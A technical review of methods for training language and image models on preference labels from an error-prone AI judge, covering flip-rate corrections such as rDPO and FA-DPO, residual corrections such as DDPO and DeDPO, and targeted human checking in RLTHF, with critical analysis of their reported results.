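The DPO loss levels off at zero as the lead grows, but the extra term keeps falling. At ε = 0.24, each label's gradient has a weight of at least 0.46, however well the policy has already learned the label. Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the scores. But a large model can memorise individual pairs, and each pair usually has only one label, so the policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the lead of whichever response the judge chose. The length of training therefore matters more than with DPO.

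A wrong value of ε does further harm. The 500 checks in the example put the flip rate between 20.3% and 27.7%. If the true rate is 24%, a preference of 90% appears as 71% in the labels. Correcting with 20.3% gives 85%, and correcting with 27.7% gives 97%. The true score gap of 2.2 becomes 1.7 or 3.4. Overestimating ε is worse than underestimating it, because the correction can push a strong preference above 100%. With ε set to 27.7%, a true preference of 95% would come out as 102%. No score gap can produce that, so the loss keeps widening the gap indefinitely.

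In the simulations with no flips, DPO had a relative error of 0.162, the Copas likelihood 0.311 and rDPO 0.445. Luo and colleagues chose ε for both corrected methods from a short list of rates, using clean validation labels. Since rDPO with ε = 0 is the same as DPO, rDPO's extra error must come from correcting for flips that were not there.

### Tests with injected flips

Researchers usually test these losses by reversing a known share of the labels in a dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the correct labels by marking the more positive review in each pair as better. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in sentiment, reversed 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random and trained for 1,000 steps. On a scale where the most positive reviews score 1, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83,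 while rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on unflipped labels. When they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the average was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data without injecting flips. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones, and the win rate rose over the starting model's by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO. They had picked ε = 0.1 because it gave rDPO the best accuracy on part of the test set, and they used the same value for cDPO, so the comparison somewhat favors rDPO.

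An independent test found much smaller gains from correcting random flips. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons. With 30% of the labels reversed, the win rate was 41.8% for DPO, 42.7% for cDPO and 43.0% for rDPO. With no labels reversed, the rates were 44.2%, 45.3% and 46.5%, respectively.

However, rDPO did far better than DPO on three newer models trained with unaltered labels. The win rates for rDPO and DPO were 81% and 74% on Llama-3.2-3B, 82% and 69% on Llama-3-8B, and 83% and 76% on Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because the dataset already contains many flips. But rDPO also trains harder on every pair, which could produce the same gains in a short run even if every label were correct. Comparing rDPO with DPO at a lower β, or with DPO trained for longer, would help separate these explanations.

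### Letting the flip rate vary between pairs

A judge is more likely to err on some pairs than on others, and a single ε ignores this. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduced flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. It uses the Copas likelihood with

ε = σ( w₀ + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … )

The features describe the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and the scores the policy implies for them. For each of these, the method uses the two responses' average and absolute difference. Training begins with a warm-up, in which the partly trained policy helps to fit the flip model. The method then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy. If a pair's estimated flip rate is 50%, its label has no effect on the policy. If the rate is higher, training pushes the policy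 towards the opposite label.

To test this, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, according to features of the pair rather than at random. With Llama-3.1-8B at the 40% level, FA-DPO ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for DPO and 64% for rDPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5%, compared with about 56% for both DPO and rDPO. With the smaller Pythia-1B, rDPO's accuracy fell to 48%, below DPO's 52%, while FA-DPO reached 71%.

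These results show that a constant rate is a poor correction when the flips follow a pattern. They are less informative about whether FA-DPO would find the pattern in a real judge's errors, because the researchers generated the flips with a logistic model of the features they had proposed, and FA-DPO then fitted a logistic model using the length features. A developer could not expect such a close match with a real judge.

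FA-DPO also has trouble correcting for a judge's preference for longer responses. It uses the absolute difference in length, so it gives a pair the same flip rate whether the judge chose the longer response or the shorter one, even though a judge that favours length makes most of its errors when it chooses the longer one. Adding a feature for which response is longer would let the flip rate differ between the two cases, but estimating that feature's effect would still take human labels.

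### Using the policy's disagreement to find flips

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't need a list of features. It gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1, which replaces 1 − ε in the Copas likelihood. A pair with w = 1 counts as it would in DPO, a pair with w = ½ has no influence, and a pair with w = 0 counts as if its label were reversed.

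The method starts with ordinary DPO so that the policy learns the general pattern of preferences. It then measures how far the policy's scores contradict each label, and divides this by a robust measure of the spread of the score leads. If the policy agrees with the label, or contradicts it by less than a chosen cut-off, the label's weight, w, stays at 1. Beyond the cut-off, w falls as the contradiction grows. The method then alternates between training the policy with these weights and recalculating them.

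Because each pair has its own weight w, training could simply lower the weight of any label the model didn't fit, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty rises more and more slowly until it levels off, so with some settings a strongly contradicted label can reach w = 0. In the language-model experiments, the cut-off was 0.85 standard deviations. At that setting, a label that the policy contradicts by two standard deviations gets a weight of about 0.64, and no weight falls below 0.54, so the method reduced the influence of suspicious labels but never reversed them.

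Even someone who knows the true scores exactly can't always tell whether a label was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, they would misclassify 12% of the labels on pairs with a two-point gap, because people choose the lower-scoring response that often. They would misclassify more on closer pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

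In simulations with random flips, RW-DPO had an average relative error of 0.381, slightly below the Copas likelihood's 0.385. Without flips, its error was 0.178, close to DPO's 0.162, because most of its weights stayed at 1. When flips occurred only on comparisons with a large true gap, it flagged 95% of them, and 91% of its flags were correct. But when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature and the features were skewed, it reduced the error in direction only from 34 degrees to 32. A policy that has learned the bias agrees with the biased labels, so its disagreements with the labels can't be used to find them.

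The language-model test used 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers reversed labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. They also tested PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues. It estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied from the policy's score gap, and mixes the losses accordingly. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those of DPO trained on the unaltered labels, so 50% means the two policies' responses were equally good.

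| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with the exact flip rate, rDPO recovered only some of the points DPO lost to flipped labels. After two passes through the data, it recovered 3.5 of 4.1 points at 10% flips, but only 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. After one pass, rDPO averaged 30.4%, barely above DPO's 30.0%.

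RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did much better, but finding flips probably doesn't explain this. Both beat DPO even when the researchers had reversed no labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels along with 11% to 13% of the others, so at least half of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict, yet its win rates were just as high. Across the three flip rates, both methods ranked an average of 62% to 63% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for DPO. They may simply train the policy in a way that the scoring reward model favours, which human evaluation would help check.

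### What the human-checked set adds

Human checks can supply the value of ε for rDPO and the Copas likelihood, but the rate at which people and the judge disagree is not always the right value. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on every pair, and the judge chooses as another person would. The judge will disagree with a single human checker on 18% of pairs, even though its labels contain no flips. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that variation, so setting ε to 18% would correct for it twice and push the scores towards infinity.

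Having two people label some of the same pairs helps here too. If the judge's labels are like another person's choices with random flips added, then

1 − 2ε = (1 − 2 × judge–human disagreement) / (1 − 2 × human–human disagreement)

If the judge and a human disagree 24% of the time, and two people disagree 18% of the time, this gives an ε of 9%. The earlier calculation gave 17.5% from the same figures because it measured the judge against a single right answer. Which value to use depends on whether the policy should learn how people's choices are split or which answer is correct. Either value may become outdated once the policy's responses change.

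The checks can also supply more than one rate. In the earlier example, people preferred the longer response in 260 of the 500 pairs, and the judge got 15 of these wrong, or 6%. They preferred the shorter response in 240 pairs, and the judge got 105 of these wrong, or 44%. The rDPO derivation works with two rates as well. When the judge chose the longer response, the corrected loss is

1.11 L(longer is better) − 0.11 L(shorter is better)

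and when it chose the shorter one, the corrected loss is

1.87 L(shorter is better) − 0.87 L(longer is better)

The judge chose the longer response in 70% of the checked pairs. With these weights, the longer response's net share is 0.70 × 1.11 − 0.30 × 0.87, or 52%, which matches people's choices. So a flip model can correct a systematic bias if it includes the feature responsible and people have measured the error rates. This version still assumes that each rate is constant. If the judge's preference for length is much stronger on essays than on code, the corrected labels will remain biased on both. With more features, developers could fit a logistic model like FA-DPO's directly to the checked pairs, where they can see which labels people reversed. But 120 disagreements will support only a few features. (Later methods use the checks to correct the loss without any flip model.)

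The checks can also serve as validation data. In the simulations, Luo and colleagues set aside 400 or 1,600 comparisons with correct labels and used them only to choose each method's settings. This gave RW-DPO the lowest relative error but did not remove the bias in direction, because choosing one or two settings uses very little of the information in the labels.

With a language model, the checks may not select the better policy. On 500 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the average accuracies of the five methods in the UltraFeedback test ranged from 62% to 66%. cDPO also had the highest accuracy on clean labels but the lowest win rate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the method whose responses did worst.

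## How can bias be corrected without a model of the errors?

A flip model can correct systematic bias only if developers know which features of a pair mislead the judge. Residual correction works without that knowledge. It trains the policy on all of the judge's labels, uses the human-checked set to measure how much the judge's errors change the loss, and subtracts the difference:

corrected loss = judge loss on the pool − (judge loss on the checks − human loss on the checks)

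The "judge loss" is the average DPO loss computed with the judge's labels, and the "human loss" is the average computed with people's labels. Prediction-powered inference corrects a win rate in the same way. Xia and colleagues (2026) built this correction into DPO for language models and named the result debiased DPO (DDPO). Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, did the same for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

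### Why the judge's errors cancel

Take any fixed policy. Let A be its average loss on the judge's labels across all pairs of the kind in the pool, and let H be its average loss on human labels for the same pairs. The first term of the corrected loss has an expected value of A. If the checks are a random sample of the pool, the term in brackets has an expected value of A − H. The corrected loss therefore averages

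A − (A − H) = H

The proof assumes nothing about the judge. Its errors could be random, or depend on response length or something nobody has thought of. The corrected loss would be right on average even if the judge always chose the worse response.

The judge that favours length picks the concise response 40% of the time, although 80% of people prefer it. Applying rDPO moved that figure to 31%, further from the truth. With residual correction, the checked pairs of this kind show that the judge's figure is on average 40 points too low. Adding those points back gives 80%, without anyone having to identify length as the cause. The policy then extends the correction to unchecked pairs that it represents similarly to the checked ones.

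Like the estimate of the flip rate, the proof needs a random sample of checks and a judge that has not learned from them. Suppose the developers fine-tuned the judge on the 500 checks until it agreed with every one. The term in brackets would then be zero, and the judge's errors on the other 99,500 pairs would go uncorrected. Pham and colleagues raise this problem with self-training, in which the policy labels the pool itself after learning from the same human labels. The simple proof also fails if the developers choose which pairs to check based on earlier answers. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that pairs are not chosen this way.

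An unbiased loss is correct on average over all the samples of 500 checks that the developers might have drawn. They have only one sample, and the variance determines how much error that sample can introduce into the policy.

### Training towards a label of 200

Pham and colleagues rewrite the corrected loss in a way that makes the variance easy to see. Code a label as 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. If the policy's scores imply a probability p that the first response is better, the DPO loss for a target t is

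−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

This is linear in t, so the three averages in the corrected loss collapse into one average over the whole pool with altered targets. An unchecked pair keeps the judge's label as its target. A checked pair gets

target = judge's label + (total pairs / checked pairs) × (human label − judge's label)

With 500 checks in a pool of 100,000, the factor is 200. The target stays at 0 or 1 where the judge and the checker agree. It becomes 200 where the judge chose 0 and the checker chose 1, and −199 where the judge chose 1 and the checker chose 0. In the DeDPO experiments, people labelled 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, so the factor was 4 and the altered targets were 4 and −3.

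The targets have the right average, even though no probability can equal 200. In the earlier example, the judge chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and the checkers reversed 105 of those choices and 15 of the others. If a label of 1 means that the longer response is better, and the judge favours it at the same rate throughout the pool, the judge's labels add up to 70,000. The corrections subtract 105 × 200 and add 15 × 200, which leaves 52,000, or 52% of the pool. People preferred the longer response in the same share of the checked pairs.

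The drawback is that the whole correction depends on 120 pairs. Each pair pushes the policy's score gap with strength t − p, the target minus the policy's predicted probability. For an ordinary label, this strength is never more than 1 and fades as the policy learns the label. For a target of 200, it stays between 199 and 200 throughout training. At the start of training, when p is one half everywhere, the 120 corrected pairs supply about a third of the total push in the dataset. If a checker accidentally clicks on the wrong response, that mistake counts as much as 200 pairs.

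As with rDPO, the loss has no lower bound. Widening the score gap by one point on a pair with a target of 200 lowers that pair's loss by more than 199. A large policy could therefore lower its loss indefinitely by memorising the 120 corrected pairs, without learning anything about the other 23,880 or so wrong labels.

Uniform sampling also makes training steps uneven. In random batches of 128 pairs, one of the 120 appears roughly every seven steps, and it then has about three times the weight of the rest of its batch combined. Including some checked pairs in every batch makes the steps more even, but there are still only 500 checks to learn from.

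### Giving the judge's labels less weight

The corrected loss belongs to the same family as the corrected win rates:

loss = human loss on the checks + λ × (judge loss on the pool − judge loss on the checks)

The term in brackets averages to zero, so every value of λ gives an unbiased loss. Setting λ = 1 applies the full residual correction, and setting λ = 0 means training on the 500 human labels alone.

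Under full correction, the two losses cancel whenever the judge and the checker agree, so 380 of the 500 human labels have no influence beyond that of the judge's identical labels. A smaller λ gives those 380 labels some influence of their own. The table assumes a very large pool and a judge that reverses the checkers' labels at random 24% of the time. The pushes are for a single check at the start of training. The last two columns give the variance of the gradient relative to training on human labels alone, first at the start and then once the policy has learned a correct two-point lead.

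| λ | Push if judge and checker agree | Push if they disagree | Variance at the start | Variance after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.29 |

At the start, the variances match those for the win rate, so full correction barely improves on human labels alone. If the judge's flip rate were above 25%, full correction would be noisier than using human labels alone.

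Full correction becomes a worse choice later in training. A policy that has learned the two-point lead already assigns high probability to most of the human labels, so they push it only slightly, but each disagreement between the judge and the human still pushes with a strength of 1. Full correction then has more than twice the variance of training on human labels alone, and the best λ has dropped from 0.52 to 0.22. No single value suits the whole run, so the method in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adjusts λ during training.

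Choosing λ well can reduce variance only so far. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that however many AI labels developers add, the variance of an unbiased correction cannot fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, unless the judge's gradients are perfectly correlated with those from human labels. In the example, that floor is 73% of the variance with human labels alone. The main error term in a theorem by Pham and colleagues shrinks with the total number of pairs rather than the number of checks, but the theorem treats the checked share as a constant and absorbs the amplification factor into it. This matters little when the factor is 4 but a great deal when it is 200.

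To get below the floor, Frankel and colleagues give up unbiasedness. They multiply the correction by a second weight, a, and show that with an unlimited pool the smallest expected squared error comes from

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias and S/n is the variance floor. For a single quantity such as a win rate, 500 checks of the example judge give a floor of about 1.9 points when expressed as a standard error. If the judge's bias is 10 points, a is 0.96 and the correction is almost complete. If the bias is 2 points, a is 0.52, because the checks can barely distinguish such a bias from chance. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the best setting was close to training on AI labels alone. With a biased judge it lay in between, and at neither level was it one of the unbiased settings.

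This makes sense when the aim is the lowest total error, but it could also keep the errors that developers most want to remove. A judge's preference for longer responses may affect relatively few of the millions of components in a policy's gradient, while sampling noise affects them all. A single value of a for the whole gradient could then be low and leave much of the length bias in place.

### When the checked pairs come from another model

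So far the checks have been a random sample of the pool. Developers may instead want to reuse human labels on responses that an older model wrote. The judge's errors on those responses may not be typical of its errors on the pool, so DDPO reweights each checked pair by a density ratio, which measures how much likelier a response is under one model than under another. For a pair (y₁, y₂) the weight is

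w = [ π_pool(y₁|x) / π_checks(y₁|x) ] × [ π_pool(y₂|x) / π_checks(y₂|x) ]

where π_pool is the model that wrote the pool's responses and π_checks is the model that wrote the checked ones. If both responses are twice as likely under the pool's model, the pair counts four times. If both are half as likely, it counts a quarter. Averaging over the older model's pairs multiplies each one by its probability under that model, which cancels the denominator and leaves the average over the pool's pairs.

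The cancellation fails for responses that the older model would never have written. The formula also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't adjust for checks made on different kinds of prompt. Since a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, these ratios can become very large for long texts.

Xia and colleagues bound how far the reward of DDPO's policy can fall short of the best possible policy's. The shortfall is at most of the order of

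(1 / βc) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w) ]

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n the number of checks, ν the rate at which judge and people disagree, v a measure of the policy's complexity, and c a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and the density ratios. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as n grows. The third disappears if the developers know w exactly, as they do when they draw the checks from the pool and w is 1.

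The second term overstates the method's benefit because the bound omits constant factors. At ν = 0.24, the term suggests that 500 checks are as useful as 500/0.24, or about 2,080. But at the start of training a disagreement has twice the effect of an ordinary label, which quadruples its contribution to the variance, and 4 × 0.24 gives the 0.96 in the table. The limit c is another difficulty, since any particular long response has a minute probability. The bound shows which quantities matter, but a developer can't use it to work out how many checks to buy.

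### DDPO with artificial and real errors

To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels and reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge. They then restored the trusted labels on a random 20% of the pairs, which served as the human-checked set. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixture of restored and unrestored labels, and with an "oracle" trained with DPO on trusted labels only.

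The policies were small models. A 125-million-parameter model continued film reviews, and Qwen2.5-1.5B handled summaries and dialogue. In the film-review test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the trusted labels in place of people. The other two tests with artificial flips used human labels from public datasets. The table gives win rates, and those for summaries and dialogue are at the lower of two randomness settings. The last row is a separate test with a real judge.

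| Test | Starting model | Naive mixing | DDPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% flipped | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flipped | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% flipped | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With artificial flips, DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between naive mixing and the oracle. At the higher randomness setting, it scored slightly above the oracle, with 63.9% against 62.1% on summaries.

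These three tests provide little evidence about systematic bias, because random flips have no pattern. They also don't show how much the AI labels contributed. A set of labels with a 40% flip rate is as informative as a set of correct labels (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of its size. The 80% of pairs with only these noisy labels were therefore about as informative as correct labels on another 3% of the dataset, and nearly all the useful information was in the 20% with trusted labels. By the variance formula, DDPO's gradient at the start of training would have been about 1.85 times as noisy as one from that 20% alone. Ordinary DPO on the trusted labels alone might have matched or beaten DDPO, but Xia and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

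It is also odd that DDPO beat the oracle, which had all of DDPO's trusted labels and five times as many in total. The result could be chance, or the corrected loss could have trained the policy harder than plain DPO does, as may have happened with rDPO.

The test with a weak judge is more realistic because the errors came from an actual model. The judge was Qwen3-1.7B, barely larger than the policy, and a much larger model, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs, so their disagreement rate was close to the 40% used in the artificial tests. DDPO closed about 60% of the gap to the oracle, and 53% at the higher randomness setting. The kind of error may not be the only reason for the smaller recovery, since the pairs and the evaluator had also changed.

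DDPO still beat naive mixing by 6.8 points when nobody had designed the errors, so this test is the best evidence for the method. But Qwen3-30B also decided the final win rates. The result therefore shows that DDPO moved the policy towards Qwen3-30B's preferences, including any preference it has for length or for responses that resemble its own, but not whether people would prefer those responses. The test also lacks a policy trained only on the trusted labels. None of the DDPO tests needed the density ratio, because the checks came from the same model as the pool.

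### Correcting the policy's win rate directly

DDPO keeps DPO's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Xia and colleagues also propose debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which drops that assumption and trains the policy to raise its win rate against the reference model. At each step, the current policy answers a batch of prompts and the judge compares its answers with the reference model's, which gives a win rate that includes the judge's bias. To estimate that bias, DIPO averages the judge's label minus the human label over the human-checked pairs, giving more weight to pairs that would be likely if the current policy had written one response and the reference model the other. It then subtracts this average from the judge's win rate to get the corrected one.

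The estimator closely resembles an earlier one in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), learns from one set of human preferences rather than combining a large AI-labelled pool with a few human checks. It uses a preference model to predict how people would compare new responses, then adds the model's errors on the observed pairs, weighted by a density ratio. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the weights are correct. When the preference model is correct, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If only the weights are correct, the weighted errors measure the preference model's bias, and adding them removes it. The idea comes from causal inference. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences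 is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that the weighted term corrects the bias of a model of outcomes.

When the preference model and the weights are both somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias on the order of 1%. Xu and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a policy whose true win rate was 68.1%. They corrupted the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the weights by computing them from the wrong reference model. When both were corrupted, the error hardly improved beyond 800 pairs, but it became much smaller when at least one was intact. As a training method, DRPO beat rDPO in 65% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model did about as well as DPO.

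DIPO uses the judge in place of the preference model. This gives it an advantage over DDPO on contested pairs, where individual labels will sometimes conflict even if the judge's preference probabilities match people's exactly. DDPO's bound counts these conflicts as disagreement, but DIPO's does not count them as judge error. However, DIPO's density ratio depends on the current policy, so it changes throughout training even if people checked a random sample of the pool. Both DIPO and DRPO clip extreme ratios to keep training stable. Clipping can bring back some bias, although the theorems avoid this by assuming that the true ratios never reach the clipping limits.

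DIPO's results are weaker than DDPO's. In the most realistic test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stood in for people, and the flawed judge was Qwen3-30B, which had stood in for people in the DDPO test. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs. On summaries at the lower randomness setting, the win rate was 77.6% for naive mixing, 79.0% for DIPO and 84.3% for the oracle. Sampled IPO, an uncorrected offline method, beat DIPO in four of the six comparisons on summaries and dialogue.

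A variant called DIPO+ reached 82.4% in the same test. It adds a win rate estimated from human labels alone to DIPO's corrected win rate, which amounts to setting λ near one half. This gives the judge less weight, so the improvement is expected from the variance argument. But the sum estimates twice the win rate, so unless β also doubles, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is half as strong relative to the win-rate term. That could explain some of the gain.

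### DeDPO against human labels alone

The DeDPO experiments include the comparison that the DDPO tests lack. Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. People labelled 1,250 of each 5,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, labelled the other 3,750. Some runs replaced Qwen's labels with labels from CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. The table gives each policy's PickScore, an automatic score from a model trained on people's choices between images.

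| Dataset and policy | 1,250 human labels alone | Naive mixing, Qwen | DeDPO, Qwen | DeDPO, CLIP | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.90 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.57 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.60 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.44 | 22.53 |

With Qwen's labels, DeDPO beat the human labels alone in all four cases. The gains on FiFA were 0.15 and 0.26, about as large as the gains from having people label every pair. On HPDv2 they were only 0.05 and 0.07.

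Naive mixing beat DeDPO by 0.03 on HPDv2 with SD1.5. DeDPO's score for SD1.5 had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 over 15 test runs with different random seeds, so the difference is probably not due to chance in generating the images. But those runs probably reused one trained model, in which case they don't show how much the scores would change with a new training run or a different choice of 1,250 pairs. On HPSv2, a second automatic score, DeDPO did better than naive mixing in the same setting, 27.70 to 27.62. Quadrupling the human labels in this setting left PickScore at 21.61, so better labels could do little to improve the results.

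The size of DeDPO's advantage depends heavily on which model evaluates the images. On FiFA with SDXL, DeDPO matched training on 5,000 human labels when scored by PickScore. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, it preferred DeDPO's about 57% of the time overall and those from the policy trained entirely on human labels about 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

Pham and colleagues also trained SD1.5 with about 1,250 human labels each time while increasing the number of AI labels from under 4,000 to nearly 99,000. DeDPO's PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, as expected if the human labels set the limit. The largest run had an amplification factor of about 80, which put its altered targets near 80 and −79, but training did not break down. Naive mixing's PickScore rose from 21.71 to 21.82 with a moderate number of AI labels, then fell to 21.69 with the most.

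### Labels that were right half the time

CLIP's labels are a good test of the explanation because they matched people's on only about 50% of pairs, compared with about 80% for Qwen's. That is no better than chance, so CLIP's labels carry almost no information about people's preferences. Yet on FiFA with SD1.5, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, compared with 21.91 with Qwen's and 21.76 with human labels alone.

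That result is the exception. In the other three cases, DeDPO with CLIP's labels either matched the score from the human labels alone or fell at most 0.04 below it. The theory predicts roughly this for a useless judge, because the correction cancels the judge's labels on average and leaves the policy learning from the 1,250 human labels, with extra noise. Without the correction, CLIP's labels did harm on FiFA with SD1.5, where the score for naive mixing fell to 21.46.

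Even the exception is smaller on another score, HPSv2, where neither judge added much. The same policy scored 27.77 with CLIP's labels and 27.80 with Qwen's, compared with 27.76 with human labels alone.

If the PickScore gain is real, it may come from how DeDPO treats the human labels. CLIP's labels contradict about half of them, so around 625 pairs get targets of 4 or −3 and keep changing the policy long after ordinary DPO would have mostly stopped learning from them. SD1.5 trained for 1,000 steps, long enough for this to matter. SDXL trained for only 100, and CLIP's labels gave it exactly the same PickScore as human labels alone. This effect could hardly have helped on HPDv2, since even 5,000 human labels made no difference to SD1.5 there.

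Accuracy doesn't explain the scores in another test either. Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels on FiFA with correct labels, then reversed 20% of them at random to give about the same accuracy as Qwen's. With these labels, DeDPO with SD1.5 scored 21.72, below both the 21.90 it scored with CLIP's far less accurate labels and the 21.76 it scored with no AI labels. They argue that the method suits systematic errors better than random ones, but the proof that it is unbiased applies equally to both.

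The gains with Qwen also need explaining. By the variance formula, 80% agreement makes 1,250 human labels worth about 1,470 at the start of training, yet on FiFA, DeDPO matched a policy trained on 5,000. The formula describes gradient noise, not image quality, so the two numbers need not agree, but the gap is wide. Running DeDPO with random labels in place of the judge's, and running DPO for longer on the 1,250 human labels, would show how much of the improvement depends on the judge.

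## Which pairs should people check, and how do they anchor a reward model?

Corrected losses leave the judge's wrong labels in the data and cancel their effect on average. Developers can instead look for the wrong labels and fix them. People can check only a tiny share of the pairs, so a model has to extend their judgement to the rest. How well that works depends on which pairs people check and how much their labels influence the model.

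### How RLTHF finds and repairs labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, which sends people the pairs on which a reward model contradicts the judge. It has six steps:

1. An AI judge labels a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. The score gap for a pair is the score of the response the judge labelled better, minus the score of the other. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative gap means that it contradicts the label.
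3. The method flips the most contradicted labels without asking anyone. To set the cut-off, it finds the gap above which agreement becomes very strong, and reverses the sign. If that gap is 3, it flips every label with a gap below −3.
4. People label the next most contradicted pairs, amounting to 4% of the quarter in each round.
5. The next training set contains each human label four times, along with the judge's labels that have clearly positive gaps. The method drops the doubtful labels in between. It drops many in the early rounds and fewer later, when the data are cleaner.
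6. A new reward model trains on this set and scores all the pairs again, including the dropped ones, and the cycle repeats. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset, and a policy trains on those labels with DPO.

A reward model's scores can conflict with labels it was trained on because, in brief training, it learns the patterns that most of the labels share. A randomly flipped label goes against those patterns, so the reward gap for that pair tends to be low or negative.

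### Where RLTHF's gains came from

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, and TL;DR, 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, with human labels on 6% of the dataset (about 9,700 pairs). On TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels on 7% (about 6,500 pairs). Both counts are far higher than the 500 in the example. RLTHF works within a quarter of the data, so people labelled 24% to 28% of the pairs it used.

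Xu and colleagues compared RLTHF with a method that used the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs and kept GPT-4o's labels for the rest. They report that RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random checking therefore gained only about one point on HH-RLHF and two points on TL;DR.

Most of RLTHF's advantage on HH-RLHF must come from how it uses the human labels after collecting them, because better targeting alone can't explain a ratio of 15.9. If a quarter of the judge's labels are wrong, a random check finds an error one time in four, so even perfect targeting would find errors only four times as often.

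An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, supports the same conclusion. It ran for five rounds with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows the reward model's accuracy.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no repetition or dropping | 75.8% | 76.0% |
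| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and dropping, the targeted labels added less than a point to what the method achieved with no human labels at all.

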